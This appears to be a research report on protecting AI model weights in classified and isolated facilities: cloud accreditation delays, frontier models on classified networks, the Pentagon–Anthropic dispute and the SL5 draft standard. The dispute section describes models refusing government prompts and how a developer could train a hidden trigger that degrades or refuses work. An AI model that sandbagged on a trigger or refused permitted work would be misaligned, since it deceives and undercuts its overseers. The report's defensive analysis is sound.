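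ProPublica revealed the arrangement in July 2025. A Microsoft engineer abroad, sometimes in China, would take on a maintenance request. An escort in the United States met the engineer on a video call, received the commands and entered them into the government's cloud, often by copying and pasting, so the engineer never logged in directly.

Many escorts didn't understand what they were entering. One contractor, Insight Global, advertised the job with pay starting at $18 an hour. The main requirement was a Secret clearance; technical skills were preferred but not required. Its team of about 50 handled hundreds of interactions a month with engineers in China. "We're trusting that what they're doing isn't malicious, but we really can't tell," one escort said. Erickson, who had worked on the system, agreed that an escort would not know if a script named "fix_servers.sh" did something harmful.

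These clouds held sensitive unclassified data at the Pentagon's Impact Levels 4 and 5, some of which directly supports military operations, and were not the air-gapped clouds used for classified data. The Defense Information Systems Agency confirmed that escorts worked in "select unclassified environments," so the case doesn't show that foreign engineers reached Secret or Top Secret regions. ProPublica found no proof that any of the engineers had attacked the systems they maintained, but this is only mildly reassuring because the escorts couldn't recognise an attack.

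Microsoft replied that its global staff had no direct access to customer data or systems, that escorts received training, and that it had an internal review process and automated code checks. A former Microsoft vice president added that activity logs could reveal problems. These controls probably made an attack harder, but Microsoft largely ran them itself, and the customer barely knew the escort system existed. John Sherman, the Pentagon's chief information officer under President Biden, had not heard of it.

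Microsoft said it had disclosed the use of escorts to the government. However, a security plan it had submitted to the Pentagon, which ProPublica obtained in August, did not mention the company's operations in China or any foreign engineers. Tom Schiller, a former Insight Global contractor, had complained about the use of escorts to a Pentagon hotline and to lawmakers in 2024. The inspector general's office at the Defense Information Systems Agency interviewed him, closed the case and passed the information to management.

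The arrangement failed as a safeguard because the escorts, who had the access, knew too little to judge the engineers' instructions. An escort who understood the work well enough to stop an attack could probably do much of it alone, and would cost far more than $18 an hour. An AI company that used low-paid escorts for outside specialists would have the same weakness. A physical air gap would prevent a malicious script from sending the weights out over a network, but the script could still corrupt them or switch off the logs. It would be safer to have a second expert review each script before an operator runs it, and to ban commands dictated during a call.

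### The rules since 2025

Within days, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth wrote in a post quoted by ProPublica that foreign engineers "from any country" should never maintain or access the department's systems. Microsoft announced that it had stopped using engineers in China for the Pentagon. According to a ProPublica follow-up, it declined to say whether engineers in other countries would replace them or whether escorts would continue. The company also confirmed that it had used a similar arrangement in its Government Community Cloud. In August, Hegseth rebuked the company in a video and announced an investigation and an outside audit, though ProPublica said it was unclear who would do the audit.

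The Pentagon's new requirements, issued in September, were narrower than Hegseth's post. According to ProPublica, they banned vendors from using personnel in China and required them to keep a record of maintenance by foreign engineers. Since vendors had to record this work, the rules evidently still allowed some foreign engineers to do it.

Congress then put a ban into the annual defence act, which President Trump signed in December 2025. The act requires the defence secretary to deny individuals from China, Russia, Iran and North Korea direct or indirect access to the department's clouds. Including indirect access matters because Microsoft had argued that its engineers never had direct access. ProPublica describes the ban as covering anyone based in those countries, while GovWin IQ's *Cloud Computing Provisions in the FY 2026 NDAA* describes it as covering their citizens. The two descriptions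 differ on whether the ban covers a Chinese citizen working in Seattle or an American working in Beijing.

The act also required a briefing to Congress by June 1, 2026, and yearly briefings for three years after that, including on security incidents. When the act passed, the Pentagon did not answer ProPublica's questions about the status of its investigation and audit. The ban covers only the Pentagon's clouds, so an AI company that trains models for its own use would have to set its own rules on who may direct repairs from abroad.

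## Delays in services and accelerators, 2014 to 2026

Approving a closed region's building, computers and staff takes time, so its customers get new services and chips later than the public does. Some services have arrived years late, and the few accelerators with known dates arrived 11 to 23 months late. For an AI company, older chips make training slower or more expensive.

Nearly all the public evidence is about Secret regions. The AWS page on its Top Secret cloud doesn't list the services or chips inside. Microsoft tells customers to ask their account representative about Top Secret authorizations.

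### Service counts

A cloud service is a single product within a cloud, such as a database or a tool for training models. Azure Government Top Secret opened in August 2021 with about 60 services, when Microsoft's Secret cloud had 73. Microsoft's public catalogue lists more than 200 products now and listed about as many in 2021, so each classified cloud had roughly a third of what the public could buy.

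These are marketing figures and don't always agree. Microsoft's *Azure Government Secret expands DoD IL6 services, receives highest level information categorization* (2022) put "more than 60" services within the Secret cloud's Impact Level 6 authorization, fewer than the 73 supposedly available ten months earlier. The 73 may have included services that the Pentagon had not yet authorized.

Amazon's figures are easier to compare because AWS lists its services by the level at which the Pentagon has authorized them. By September 2021, AWS had 37 authorized services in its Secret region and 71 in GovCloud, its separate cloud for sensitive but unclassified government work. AWS's *DoD CC SRG*, a table that the company keeps up to date, gave these totals in November 2026:

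| Region | Authorized services by September 2021 | Authorized services in November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Secret | 37 | Just under 80 |
| GovCloud | 71 | 148 |
| Public US regions | Unknown | 170 |

Both government lists have roughly doubled, so the Secret region still has about half as many services as GovCloud. The comparison is rough because the newer table counts some versions of the same database separately. The comparison also leaves out public services that the Pentagon has never authorized at any level, so the gap with the full public catalogue is wider.

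An AI company would care more about which services are missing. The Secret region has rented servers, storage and Kubernetes, a system for placing jobs on machines. It also has SageMaker, for training models, and Bedrock, for running them. It lacks AgentCore, which runs AI agents, and an outside assessor was still examining Kiro, a coding tool. A frontier developer usually brings its own training software and could manage without most of the missing services.

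Some services reached classified clouds years after their public launch. AWS announced SageMaker for its Secret region in October 2023 (*Introducing Amazon SageMaker*, 2023), almost six years after the public launch. Microsoft's version of Kubernetes reached Azure's Secret cloud in December 2020, about two and a half years after the public could use it. It reached Azure's Top Secret cloud eight months later.

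### Accelerator dates

The table gives the month when Amazon or Microsoft first rented out servers with each chip, which can be well after the chipmaker launched it.

| Accelerator | Cloud | Public release | Secret or Top Secret region | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NVIDIA V100 (32 GB) | Amazon | December 2018 | Unknown | Unknown |
| NVIDIA A100 | Amazon | November 2020 | Unknown | Unknown |
| NVIDIA A10G | Amazon | November 2021 | October 2023 (Secret) | 23 months |
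| NVIDIA H100 | Amazon | July 2023 | August 2024 (Secret) | 13 months |
| NVIDIA L4 | Amazon | April 2024 | February 2025 (Secret) | 11 months |
| NVIDIA H200 | Microsoft | Late 2024 | December 2025 (both) | About a year |
| Amazon Trainium2 | Amazon | December 2024 | Unknown | Unknown |
| NVIDIA B200 | Amazon | May 2025 | Unknown | Unknown |
| NVIDIA B300 | Amazon | November 2025 | Unknown | Unknown |

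An unknown date doesn't mean that the chip never arrived. Amazon may have installed it without saying so, especially in a Top Secret region.

The H100 and H200 are the chips most relevant to frontier training. AWS (2024) announced the H100 for its Secret region about 13 months after the public release, and Microsoft's *Unlocking New Possibilities* (2025) announced the H200 for both of its classified clouds after about a year. The A10G and L4 are smaller chips, used mostly for graphics and for running models. The delay was 23 months for the A10G and 11 months for the L4, which AWS (2025) announced. The drop is encouraging because the two chips belong to successive generations of the same Amazon product line, but two chips are too few to establish a trend.

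A year is roughly one generation of chips. By the time Microsoft's classified customers got the H200, Amazon was already renting B200 and B300 servers to the public. According to AWS (2026), its B200 servers have up to twice the performance of its H200 servers for training and running models. At that rate, a developer restricted to H200s would need about twice as many chips to finish the same training run in the same time.

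The dates also don't show how many chips arrived. Microsoft says customers can scale its H200 servers up to thousands of GPUs, but that is the product's capability, not the number installed in a classified region. Amazon's SageMaker announcement mentioned training on "tens of instances" (rented servers). With eight GPUs in each, that would be a few hundred GPUs, compared with the 6,144 that Reflection AI used to pretrain Beam. Neither company publishes the number of accelerators in its classified regions, so there is no public evidence that any of these regions could support a frontier training run.

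### Why the delays happen

#### Ordinary rollout and hardware supply

Cloud companies install a new chip in a few large regions first and add others as they get more hardware. The B300 reached Amazon's public regions in Hyderabad and São Paulo in August 2026, according to AWS (2026), nine months after its first release. Those regions need no air gap or cleared staff, yet the delay was almost as long as the Secret region's delay for the L4.

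New chips have also reached GovCloud late, although it is unclassified. The V100 arrived nine months late (AWS, 2019), the B200 a year late, and the A100 21 months late, in August 2022 (AWS, 2022). GovCloud has its own security rules and approvals, so these delays aren't purely due to supply. But they suggest that a Secret region would often get new chips late even if nobody had to approve them.

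The companies presumably send scarce chips first to the regions with the most paying customers. An AI company that bought its own accelerators for an isolated site would not be in that queue. The weapons laboratories already buy their own machines.

#### Accreditation

Classified services have to meet many more requirements than unclassified ones. AWS says assessors checked 859 security controls for its Secret region, compared with about 421 for GovCloud's authorizations at Impact Levels 4 and 5. Many of those controls protect the whole region and don't have to be rebuilt for each service, but someone still has to examine each new service.

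A service may remain unavailable after it is approved. In one batch of ten services that the Pentagon authorized for the Secret region, AWS marked five as not yet available to customers, evidently because it had more work to do on them.

The November 2026 table also gives little sign of a long queue at the Pentagon. About 100 of the listed services lacked authorization for the Secret region, but the table showed only two under DISA review and one under outside assessment. Amazon may not have submitted most of the rest, which would be odd given the JWCC contract's 30-day deadline for submissions. Some services may have exceptions, and the table may not show the earliest stages of review. The expense of accreditation could also discourage Amazon from submitting a service at all, in which case accreditation would delay services without creating a queue.

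Approval can be fast when a product is important enough. Microsoft announced OpenAI's GPT-5.2 for its Secret and Top Secret clouds on the *Azure Government* blog in January 2026, about five weeks after the model's public release. The model could run on accelerators already installed in those clouds.

#### Dependence on outside systems

Some services are of little use behind an air gap. CloudFront delivers web pages from sites close to users around the world, and Shield protects public websites from floods of traffic. Neither is authorized for GovCloud or the Secret region. Many programs do need the certificates that Amazon's Certificate Manager handles, but the service is authorized only in GovCloud and not in the Secret region, so customers there have to get certificates another way.

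Software from other companies also has to be brought in. AWS said that its software marketplace in the Secret region opened with 170 products from 30 vendors. Dependence on the outside is therefore a good explanation for some missing services, but not for late GPUs, because staff can bring in the drivers and firmware a GPU needs along with the server.

#### Small demand

Low demand explains other gaps. The Secret region lacks Amazon's services for medical records and genetic data, which few people would need on a Secret network. But it also lacks Amazon's translation, speech transcription and image recognition services, which GovCloud has and intelligence analysts could surely use. Some of these may be available to intelligence agencies under a separate authorization that the Pentagon's table doesn't cover.

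In June 2026, 13 years after the CIA's first cloud contract, Amazon wrote that many intelligence workloads "have yet to migrate" and that the cost of moving had kept some agencies on their own systems. A vendor has less reason to install expensive chips early if it doesn't know when customers will come, and slow purchasing weakens that incentive further. Amazon reports that CIA Director John Ratcliffe described cutting the agency's acquisition times from 12–24 months to under six.

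#### Power and cleared installers

There is little direct evidence on whether power or staffing caused delays. Most large data centers have enough power for a few racks of GPUs, so power probably didn't delay the first H100s, but it could easily delay an expansion to hundreds of megawatts.

A vendor that hired installers only after ordering the hardware could lose most of a year waiting for their clearances. Constantin (2026) writes in *CoreWeave & Leidos are building a classified AI cloud for US spies* that "the constraint is not chips but clearance." That is a journalist's judgment, and "clearance" could mean clearing people or approving the whole facility.

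Ordinary rollout is the best-supported explanation for the delays in accelerators, though approval and installation probably add some months. For services, vendors' priorities and the work of adapting each product seem to matter at least as much as waiting for official approval. An AI company could avoid much of this delay by buying hardware directly and running only the software it needs.

### A second Secret region and Amazon's $50 billion plan

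AWS announced a second Secret region, Secret-West, in June 2025 (Nextgov, *AWS launches second secret cloud region for defense, intel customers*, 2025) and opened it on October 22 (AWS, 2025). It has several availability zones and lets agencies keep a copy of their work far from the first region. AWS didn't say which accelerators the region contains.

In November, Amazon announced a much larger plan to invest up to $50 billion in AI and supercomputing for the government, adding nearly 1.3 gigawatts of capacity across its Top Secret, Secret and GovCloud regions, according to SiliconANGLE (2025). If Amazon builds all of it, the combined capacity would be about 44 times the power draw of El Capitan and somewhat more than Epoch AI's estimate for the computing hardware at Amazon's New Carlisle site, one of today's largest AI sites.

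GovCloud is unclassified, however, and Amazon hasn't said how much of the capacity will go there. Amazon will also spread the capacity over several regions, so a single training run could probably use only part of it.

Seven months later, Amazon still described the capacity as a goal. Washington Technology's *AWS launches Secret Cloud for industry's classified workloads* (2026) quotes Dave Levy, who runs Amazon's public sector business, saying at the end of June that "the goal is to provide 1.3 gigawatts." Amazon does not appear to have announced since then that any of this capacity is running. Because the plan is for "up to $50 billion," Amazon could also spend less.

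### Amazon's Secret cloud for contractors

At the same June event, Amazon opened AWS Secret Cloud for Industry. Defence contractors own some of the classified systems they use to design weapons, and until then they generally had to build and run the computers for these systems on their own premises. The new service lets cleared contractors and research institutions run such systems on Amazon's machines in Secret-East, the original Secret region.

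This one is in use, and Northrop Grumman was the first contractor to run classified work on it. Amazon says setting up a new classified environment takes days, instead of the months contractors typically need to buy hardware and fit out a facility. It also says Northrop's first job would have required months of hardware purchases. These are the vendor's figures for a launch customer, and they leave out the time a company needs to get its own clearances.

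Levy credited DISA and DCSA, which oversees contractors' classified systems, with helping in what Washington Technology calls a "yearslong effort." Amazon's Secret region had existed since 2017, so contractors were waiting mainly for an approved way to use it rather than for Amazon to build it. This is probably the clearest case of rules, more than hardware, keeping customers out of a classified cloud.

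An AI company could use the service only if it had a facility clearance and classified work to run there, so an ordinary commercial training run would not qualify.

Amazon also offered intelligence agencies up to $1 billion in credits through October 2030. An agency earns them by moving work to Amazon's cloud under its existing contract. The credits don't add machines, but they may increase demand, which could persuade Amazon to install new chips sooner. The discount also makes agencies more dependent on Amazon. Contractors and research institutions can get up to $20 million in separate credits for moving to the new Secret cloud.

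### CoreWeave and Leidos

CoreWeave rents GPUs to many of the leading AI developers, so its machines resemble those in a frontier training cluster more than an ordinary government cloud's do. On July 30, 2026, it announced a partnership with Leidos, a large defence contractor. CoreWeave "plans to offer" its cloud inside data centers accredited as SCIFs (CoreWeave, 2026). Leidos would handle accreditation support, security architecture, cyber operations and customization for each agency.

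The planned services include secure environments for training models as well as running them. CoreWeave says it will use the same technology as the most advanced AI deployments. If it did so at large scale, government customers would have something much closer to a commercial training cluster than they are known to have now.

But the announcement gives no location, opening date or number of GPUs. It describes the features as "envisioned" and says that federal spending priorities and agencies' needs will determine what the companies deploy. CoreWeave also has a commercial reason to announce early. Constantin points out that the company depends on a handful of very large customers and would benefit from government ones.

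## Frontier models on classified networks, 2024 to 2026

Running a trained model takes far fewer accelerators than training one, so developers have put their models on classified networks without building very large clusters there. These copies run in facilities the developers don't control. In 2026 the Pentagon and Anthropic went to court over how much influence a developer keeps over such a copy.

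### Deployments and delays

On May 7, 2024, Microsoft announced that it had installed OpenAI's GPT-4 in its air-gapped Top Secret cloud. By then, the public had been using GPT-4 for almost 14 months. DefenseScoop's *Microsoft deploys GPT-4 large language model for Pentagon use* (2024) reported that Pentagon staff still had to wait because the government had not yet accredited the tool, and that a Microsoft executive declined to predict when it would.

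Defence and intelligence agencies have used Anthropic's model Claude since 2024, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). Claude reached them through other companies, including the defence software firm Palantir and Amazon's cloud business. In March 2025 the Pentagon began using Claude Gov, a set of models Anthropic made for national security customers. Anthropic made them partly because the ordinary versions may refuse to work with classified material, according to its *Brief of Petitioner* (2026).

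| Model | Public release | Arrival on a classified network | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | May 2024 (Top Secret) | Almost 14 months, plus accreditation |
| Claude | March 2024 for Claude 3 | 2024, month unclear | Under ten months, if agencies started with Claude 3 |
| Claude Gov | None | March 2025 | No public version to compare |
| GPT-5.2 | December 2025 | January 2026 (Secret and Top Secret) | About five weeks |
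| ChatGPT and Grok | Versions unclear | By September 2026 | Unknown |
| Gemini | Version unclear | Agreement in May 2026 | Unknown |

The drop from 14 months to five weeks is large, though it is based on two Microsoft announcements. Microsoft had to prepare an air-gapped system that could run a model like GPT-4, and it already had one by the time of GPT-5.2. New models now reach classified networks much faster than new chips do.

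The Pentagon signed up more developers in 2026. OpenAI announced a deal at the end of February, within hours of the Pentagon's break with Anthropic. On May 1 the Pentagon announced agreements to use AI from seven companies on classified systems, according to the Associated Press' *US military reaches deals with 7 tech companies to use their AI* (2026). *Pentagon Reaches AI Deals For Classified Network Use* (Setty, 2026) names Google, Nvidia and SpaceX, which owns Grok's developer, xAI. The agreements don't establish that the models have been deployed, and it doesn't appear to be public which versions run at which classification level.

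GenAI.mil, the Pentagon's chatbot portal for more than 3 million people, is a separate, unclassified system. *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon's enterprise genAI portal* (Vincent, 2026) reports that the portal's models are cleared for Impact Level 5. ChatGPT joined the portal on August 31, 2026, seven months after GPT-5.2 reached Microsoft's Top Secret cloud, which suggests that a higher classification level doesn't always mean a longer wait.

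A government system can also offer a model without the tools and connections usually built around it. In *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (Vincent, 2026), one official said that 20 minutes with Claude at home could replace four hours of work on government systems. GenAI.mil did not let the official build agents or connect the model to an inbox. This account comes from one anonymous user of an unclassified portal, but an air gap would make such connections even harder.

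### Running a model without its developer

The California order describes in unusual public detail how a developer hands over a model. Anthropic supplies the weights to the Pentagon or one of the Pentagon's main contractors and has no further role in the deployment. How the weights cross the air gap isn't public for these networks, although in the Los Alamos case guards carried model weights in briefcases.

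Cloud providers and the Pentagon then test the model by giving it prompts that imitate real tasks and comparing its answers with those of earlier models and people. Anthropic doesn't run or supervise these tests, but it responds to the Pentagon's feedback and requests. Officials decide whether to approve the model for use.

Once the model is running, its weights don't change. Anthropic can't access, alter or shut down the model, or see the prompts. Claude Gov includes a safeguard that scores each prompt for risk, but the scores stay inside the network and the safeguard can't block anything. The Pentagon and whoever runs the platform can presumably see prompts and outputs, subject to the usual clearances and need-to-know.

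Anthropic's usage policy still applied on these networks, but only as a contract. The company could not enforce it technically or directly observe how the Pentagon used the model.

To update a model, Anthropic trains a new one and delivers a complete new set of weights, whereas ordinary software can take a small patch. The Pentagon and the cloud provider then test the new model, as they did the previous one. This makes updates slow, even though the weights are easy to carry in.

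A model moved to a closed network keeps the behavior its developer trained into the weights. In 2025 the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, a civilian health agency, used the commercial version of Claude, which refused some of its prompts. Anthropic had to work with its partners and the agency to fix this. On a closed network the refusals would have continued, because they come from the weights and don't depend on an outside connection. The Pentagon has tried to limit refusals in advance with at least one developer, seeking "minimal refusal rates" in its contract with OpenAI, according to Biddle (2026), in *The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No*.

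### Tuning on classified data

When a user puts a classified report into a prompt, the model can use it to answer without any change to its weights. Tuning does change the weights, because it continues the model's training on a smaller set of new data.

Microsoft said in 2024 that customers of its Top Secret cloud would be able to tune GPT-4 and add their own data, but little seems to have come of this. In March 2026 MIT Technology Review reported that the Pentagon was discussing secure environments in which companies would train military versions of their models on classified data. According to The Decoder's summary of that report, the rules had until then let models read classified data but not be trained on it.

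Under the plan, the Pentagon would keep ownership of the data, and only company staff with clearances could see it. The Pentagon would test the idea on unclassified data first. It doesn't appear to have announced that training on classified data has begun.

The main danger, as quoted in beSpacific's *Pentagon is planning for AI companies to train on classified data*, is that surveillance reports or battlefield assessments could become embedded in the model. A user without a need to know might then get the model to repeat them. Ordinary access controls work on files, and nobody can reliably identify which of a model's billions of weights hold a particular secret. The safest rule would be to restrict the model to people authorized to see all of its tuning data, but very few people could then use a model tuned on several compartments. The developer also could not take the tuned weights back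 to its own systems.

The Pentagon also needs legal permission to change a model. Business Law Today's *When Deft Hands Are Needed* (2026) notes that contractors must grant the necessary intellectual property rights, and that the Pentagon published a guide to negotiating for them in August 2025.

Tuning needs much less computing power than training a model from scratch, so a few hundred accelerators in a classified region may be enough. No one is publicly known to have trained a frontier model from scratch on a classified network. These deployments, like the model at Los Alamos, are therefore evidence only about guarding finished models.

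### The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

In autumn 2025 the Pentagon asked Anthropic to let it use Claude for all lawful purposes. Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept two, on lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. On February 27, 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced that he was having the company designated a supply-chain risk. Formal designations followed in early March under two laws.

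Emil Michael, the Pentagon official who had negotiated with Anthropic, also wrote the risk assessment. He argued that Anthropic might disable Claude or change its behaviour during a military operation. He noted that an Anthropic executive had once questioned a contractor about the use of Claude in an operation. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) uses press reports in the court record to identify that operation as the January capture of Venezuela's president. Anthropic told the Pentagon before the designation that it did not object to that use.

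Anthropic replied that it had no access to Claude on classified systems and no way to switch it off. It added that a saboteur would have quietly accepted the Pentagon's terms instead of arguing in public.

The government soon stopped relying on the claim that Anthropic could shut off Claude remotely. On March 17, Michael declared that Anthropic was reasonably likely to alter or shut off Claude before or during an operation. In his second declaration, a week later, he discussed only the danger of new versions. According to S&P Global, the government's lawyer did not dispute at a March hearing that Anthropic could not alter a deployed model. A later filing said that real-time access was not the Pentagon's "true concern."

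There is fairly good technical evidence that Anthropic had no connection to the closed networks running its models, and a vendor without such a connection can't change a model already running there. Most of the evidence comes from a declaration by Anthropic's head of public sector work, who had an obvious interest in the outcome. But the government and its contractors run the networks and could have found a hidden connection, and they offered no evidence of one.

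New versions are a more serious problem. A developer could train a model to behave normally until a particular phrase or date appears, then give worse answers or refuse to work. Testers who don't know the trigger could easily miss this behavior. The model would need no contact with its developer, so the air gap would not prevent this. Milder changes could also be hard to spot. Lawfare describes the government's worry as undisclosed guardrails that implement the company's private moral views.

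The same could happen with any developer's model. In the California case, the Pentagon conceded that Claude was no riskier than other "black box" models but argued that it could no longer trust Anthropic. Judge Rita Lin rejected that argument on August 27. She found no reason to suspect Anthropic of planning sabotage and ruled that the government had unlawfully punished the company for its public criticism. She also noted that many of the Pentagon's software suppliers could try to hide unwanted functions in their updates.

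Lin's ruling covered only one of the two designations. The other rested on a 2018 law that defines supply-chain risk more broadly, and only the federal appeals court in Washington, D.C., can review decisions under that law. At the hearing in May, Judge Gregory Katsas suggested setting aside the kill switch and considering the model's unpredictability, according to Axios' *Government doubles down on Anthropic blacklisting in court arguments* (2026).

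On September 25 the appeals court upheld the designation by two votes to one. Katsas wrote that Anthropic shapes Claude's behaviour through the training of each new version, and that the Pentagon can't use AI systems "trapped in amber." He held that it didn't matter under the 2018 law whether Anthropic's motives were good. Judge Karen Henderson dissented because she thought the law covered deceptive acts and was never meant for a contractor that openly enforces the limits on its product.

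The majority did not find that Anthropic could interfere with a running copy. Its reasoning depends on the customer's need for new versions, and how much the customer needs them is debatable. A military that could keep using the same model for two years would depend on its developer much less, but its model would fall behind newer ones.

Anthropic asked for a rehearing on October 13. It argues in its petition that the ruling gives the defence secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026). The case was still open in mid-November, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*.

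### Moving classified work off Claude

President Trump's announcement on February 27 gave the Pentagon six months to stop using Claude. In early March the department's chief information officer set a 180-day limit, which ran out around the start of September. The March ruling in California suspended one designation but didn't require the Pentagon to keep using Claude. The other designation stayed in force.

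On September 10 Michael told reporters that about 90% of the classified work had moved. The work on Maven, Palantir's system for intelligence and targeting, had moved months earlier, and he expected the rest to follow by the end of the month. If it did, the move took about seven months and slightly missed both deadlines. The Pentagon doesn't appear to have confirmed that the move is complete.

Some civilian agencies moved much faster because they had less to replace. The Office of Personnel Management blocked Claude almost immediately, and the Treasury removed Anthropic's models from its systems within about a week. On classified networks, other companies had built Claude into their own products, and each replacement model needed testing. The military was also fighting a war, and Engadget's *The Defense Department reportedly plans to train AI models* notes reports that it used Claude in the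 attack on Iran even after Trump's order.

Michael said it had been a mistake to depend on a single model, whichever company made it. He also said that Maven's users liked ChatGPT better than Claude and found Grok faster than both, though he was not a neutral judge by then. Having several suppliers protects a customer if one refuses to deliver the next version, but it also means there are more sets of weights to test and guard.

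### Copies outside the developer's control

OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI have let copies of their models run where the companies can't monitor them. A developer that can't see prompts or reach the machines presumably can't see who opens the weight file either. It has to rely on the host's guards, vetting and logs, and the government's record with those is mixed.

The developers may have judged that a classified region is at least as secure as their own data centers, which would favour the government's methods. They also had commercial reasons. Anthropic's 2025 agreement with the Pentagon was worth up to $200 million, and the company told the California court that losing defence work and related business could cost it billions of dollars in 2026 revenue. The developers' willingness to use classified regions is therefore only weak evidence that the weights are safe, and so is the lack of any publicly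 known theft.

A running copy of a model is easier to protect than a training cluster in some ways. It doesn't produce new checkpoints every few minutes, and researchers don't need to change its code every day. Most people on the network only send it questions. But each additional copy gives thieves another place to steal the model from, so the model is only as secure as its least secure host.

Taking a copy back is also hard. In the remarks Vincent reports, Michael did not say what would happen to Claude's weights after the move. The Pentagon could delete them and certify the deletion, but Anthropic could not independently verify it.

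A developer could keep more control by encrypting the weights and releasing the key only to approved machines, for a limited time. If the host misused the model or lost track of a copy, the developer could decline to renew the key. But this would be a kill switch, which the Pentagon said it feared. If a customer insists on full control of a model, the developer has to trust it with the weights. An AI company that trains on its own isolated site avoids this conflict until it delivers the model to someone else.

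## The SL5 draft standard and isolated training, 2024 to 2026

The government wrote its rules for classified information, so AI companies have no official standard for building an isolated training site. In March 2026, the SL5 Task Force published a first draft of a standard for these sites. The draft adapts classified practice into rules for private companies and aims for SL5, the highest security level on a scale that RAND introduced in 2024.

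### RAND's five levels

Each level describes the attackers that a company could probably stop:

| Level | Attackers |
|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs, and skilled hackers who attack at random |
| SL2 | Professional hackers making opportunistic attacks with moderate effort |
| SL3 | Criminal syndicates, terrorist groups, industrial spies and disloyal employees |
| SL4 | Leading state hacking groups in their standard operations, which the top countries can run more than 100 times a year |
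| SL5 | The most capable states in their top-priority operations |

Each level includes all the measures of the levels below it. Many of these measures are ordinary good practice. Serious isolation starts at SL4, where a company isolates the machines that store its weights, bans other devices nearby and uses hardware to limit how fast data can leave.

RAND interviewed 32 experts and compiled 38 ways to steal model weights. The experts agreed far more about what weaker attackers could do than about what states could. They were especially divided over side-channel attacks, which pick up leaked signals such as radio emissions. Many national security experts said that the vast majority of top state operations they knew about had never become public. SL5, the level meant to stop such operations, therefore has the least public evidence behind it.

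RAND also saw a commercial obstacle to isolation, since customers need to reach the models online. This obstacle matters less in the main case Thiergart and colleagues consider, a laboratory close to automating AI research. They expect such a laboratory to get more value from using a model in its own research than from selling access to it, so it could afford to keep the model offline.

### Proposals from 2025

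Nevo, first author on the RAND study, wrote in *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5* (2025) that no existing facility could both make full use of frontier AI and defend it against the most capable states.

Nevo wanted the US government to begin with a feasibility study that covered whether it could convert existing sites. It would then pay for small pilot sites that would run finished models but not pretrain new ones. In an emergency, these sites could also house a model that turned out, after training, to need much better protection. Full-size facilities would come last and cost tens of billions of dollars. The government would own them and run them with private partners, much as it does the national laboratories.

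The argument for public money is that a company suffers only part of the harm from a theft and may fall behind competitors if it alone spends heavily on security. Nevo gave the example of Google DeepMind, which planned only SL2 for models that could substantially help someone cause a mass-casualty event.

The SL5 Task Force, founded in March 2025, works mainly through AI companies. It wants US developers to be able to reach SL5 within three to six months of deciding to, according to the Institute for Security and Technology's *The Security Level 5 Taskforce*. According to the same page, the best current practice at AI companies falls short of SL5, and automated AI research will probably arrive before SL5 does.

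The draft is meant to make SL5 possible by 2028 or 2029, so it concentrates on measures that take years to prepare, such as buildings and chips. Security staff from Anthropic and OpenAI contributed, as did Rob Joyce, a former cybersecurity director of the NSA, though contributors did not necessarily endorse all of it. The draft cites a January 2026 statement by Anthropic's chief executive that AI might be one or two years from building its own successors. If he is right, even a company that starts preparing now could fail to reach SL5 in time.

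### The network and the weight enclaves

Thiergart and colleagues assume a state operation with about 1,000 experts and up to $1 billion. Such an operation would be years ahead of public knowledge and could use access built up over decades. A company facing this opponent has to expect some of its defences to fail.

The SL5 draft standard places isolated weight enclaves inside a larger isolated network, the SL5 Network. The SL5 Network has no connection to outside networks but can join several data centers and offices through encrypted links. The enclaves contain the systems with direct access to the protected weights. Each enclave must fit in a single facility, and no network may connect two enclaves directly.

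Suppose a researcher in a San Francisco office wants to change how a model trains:

1. The researcher writes the new code on a computer in the SL5 Network. Less sensitive experiments can run there, in confined environments with limited privileges.
2. The company tests the code and adds a digital signature.
3. The signed code enters the enclave. The accelerators there check the signature and refuse anything unsigned.
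4. The training job runs inside the enclave, and only a small amount of data, such as measurements of the model's progress, comes back out.

Nobody may write and run code interactively inside an enclave. This removes an easy method of attack for an insider, but it would slow repairs, because every attempted fix for an unfamiliar fault would have to be tested and signed.

Two encryptors from different manufacturers encrypt traffic between sites, one after the other, as in the NSA's program for commercial products. If the two enclaves need to exchange more data than the outbound limit allows, staff must carry it on encrypted drives.

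This is stricter than SIPRNet or JWICS, where encryptors let sites exchange data freely. It also makes a courier's drive one of the most sensitive objects in the company. The outbound limit doesn't cover data carried out on a drive, and removable media were a weak point on both SIPRNet and the CIA's DevLAN. The draft requires two people to approve operations on the weights, which should help if the company enforces the rule every time.

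### How a slow connection protects the weights

The outbound limit is the draft's most useful addition to classified practice. Hardware at the edge of the enclave caps how fast data can leave, whatever the software or the users do. The cap still works if a thief has defeated every other control and nobody has noticed.

Thiergart and colleagues do not specify a figure, so the numbers here are only illustrative. A full copy of a model with 2 trillion one-byte weights is 2 terabytes, or 16 trillion bits. A connection that carries 1 million bits a second would take 16 million seconds, or about 185 days, to transfer it. If a token of text takes up four bytes, the same connection carries roughly 31,000 tokens a second.

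| Outbound limit | Time to copy all the weights | Text it can carry |
|---|---|---|
| 1 megabit a second | 185 days | About 31,000 tokens a second |
| 100 megabits a second | 44 hours | About 3.1 million tokens a second |
| 10 gigabits a second | 27 minutes | About 310 million tokens a second |

One megabit a second is plenty for people who read the model's answers, but it might be too little for a company that automates its research. If each AI agent produced 50 tokens a second, the connection could carry the output of only about 600 agents. To reduce this traffic, the draft suggests removing the model's intermediate reasoning from its answers before they leave, combining results, or sending out only a plan for weaker models to carry out.

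To copy the weights in 185 days, the thief would also have to use the whole connection, which would crowd out legitimate traffic and probably attract attention. A thief who used only a tenth of the capacity would need about five years, by which time better models should have made the copy much less valuable. During training, the weights change constantly and pieces from different weeks wouldn't fit together, so the thief would have to copy a single saved checkpoint before anyone deleted it.

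Storing each weight in half a byte would cut the time needed to steal the model to about 93 days, though this usually lowers the model's quality. If ten enclaves held the same model, a thief inside all of them could instead take a different tenth from each and finish in under 19 days. A company should therefore set one limit for all the copies together.

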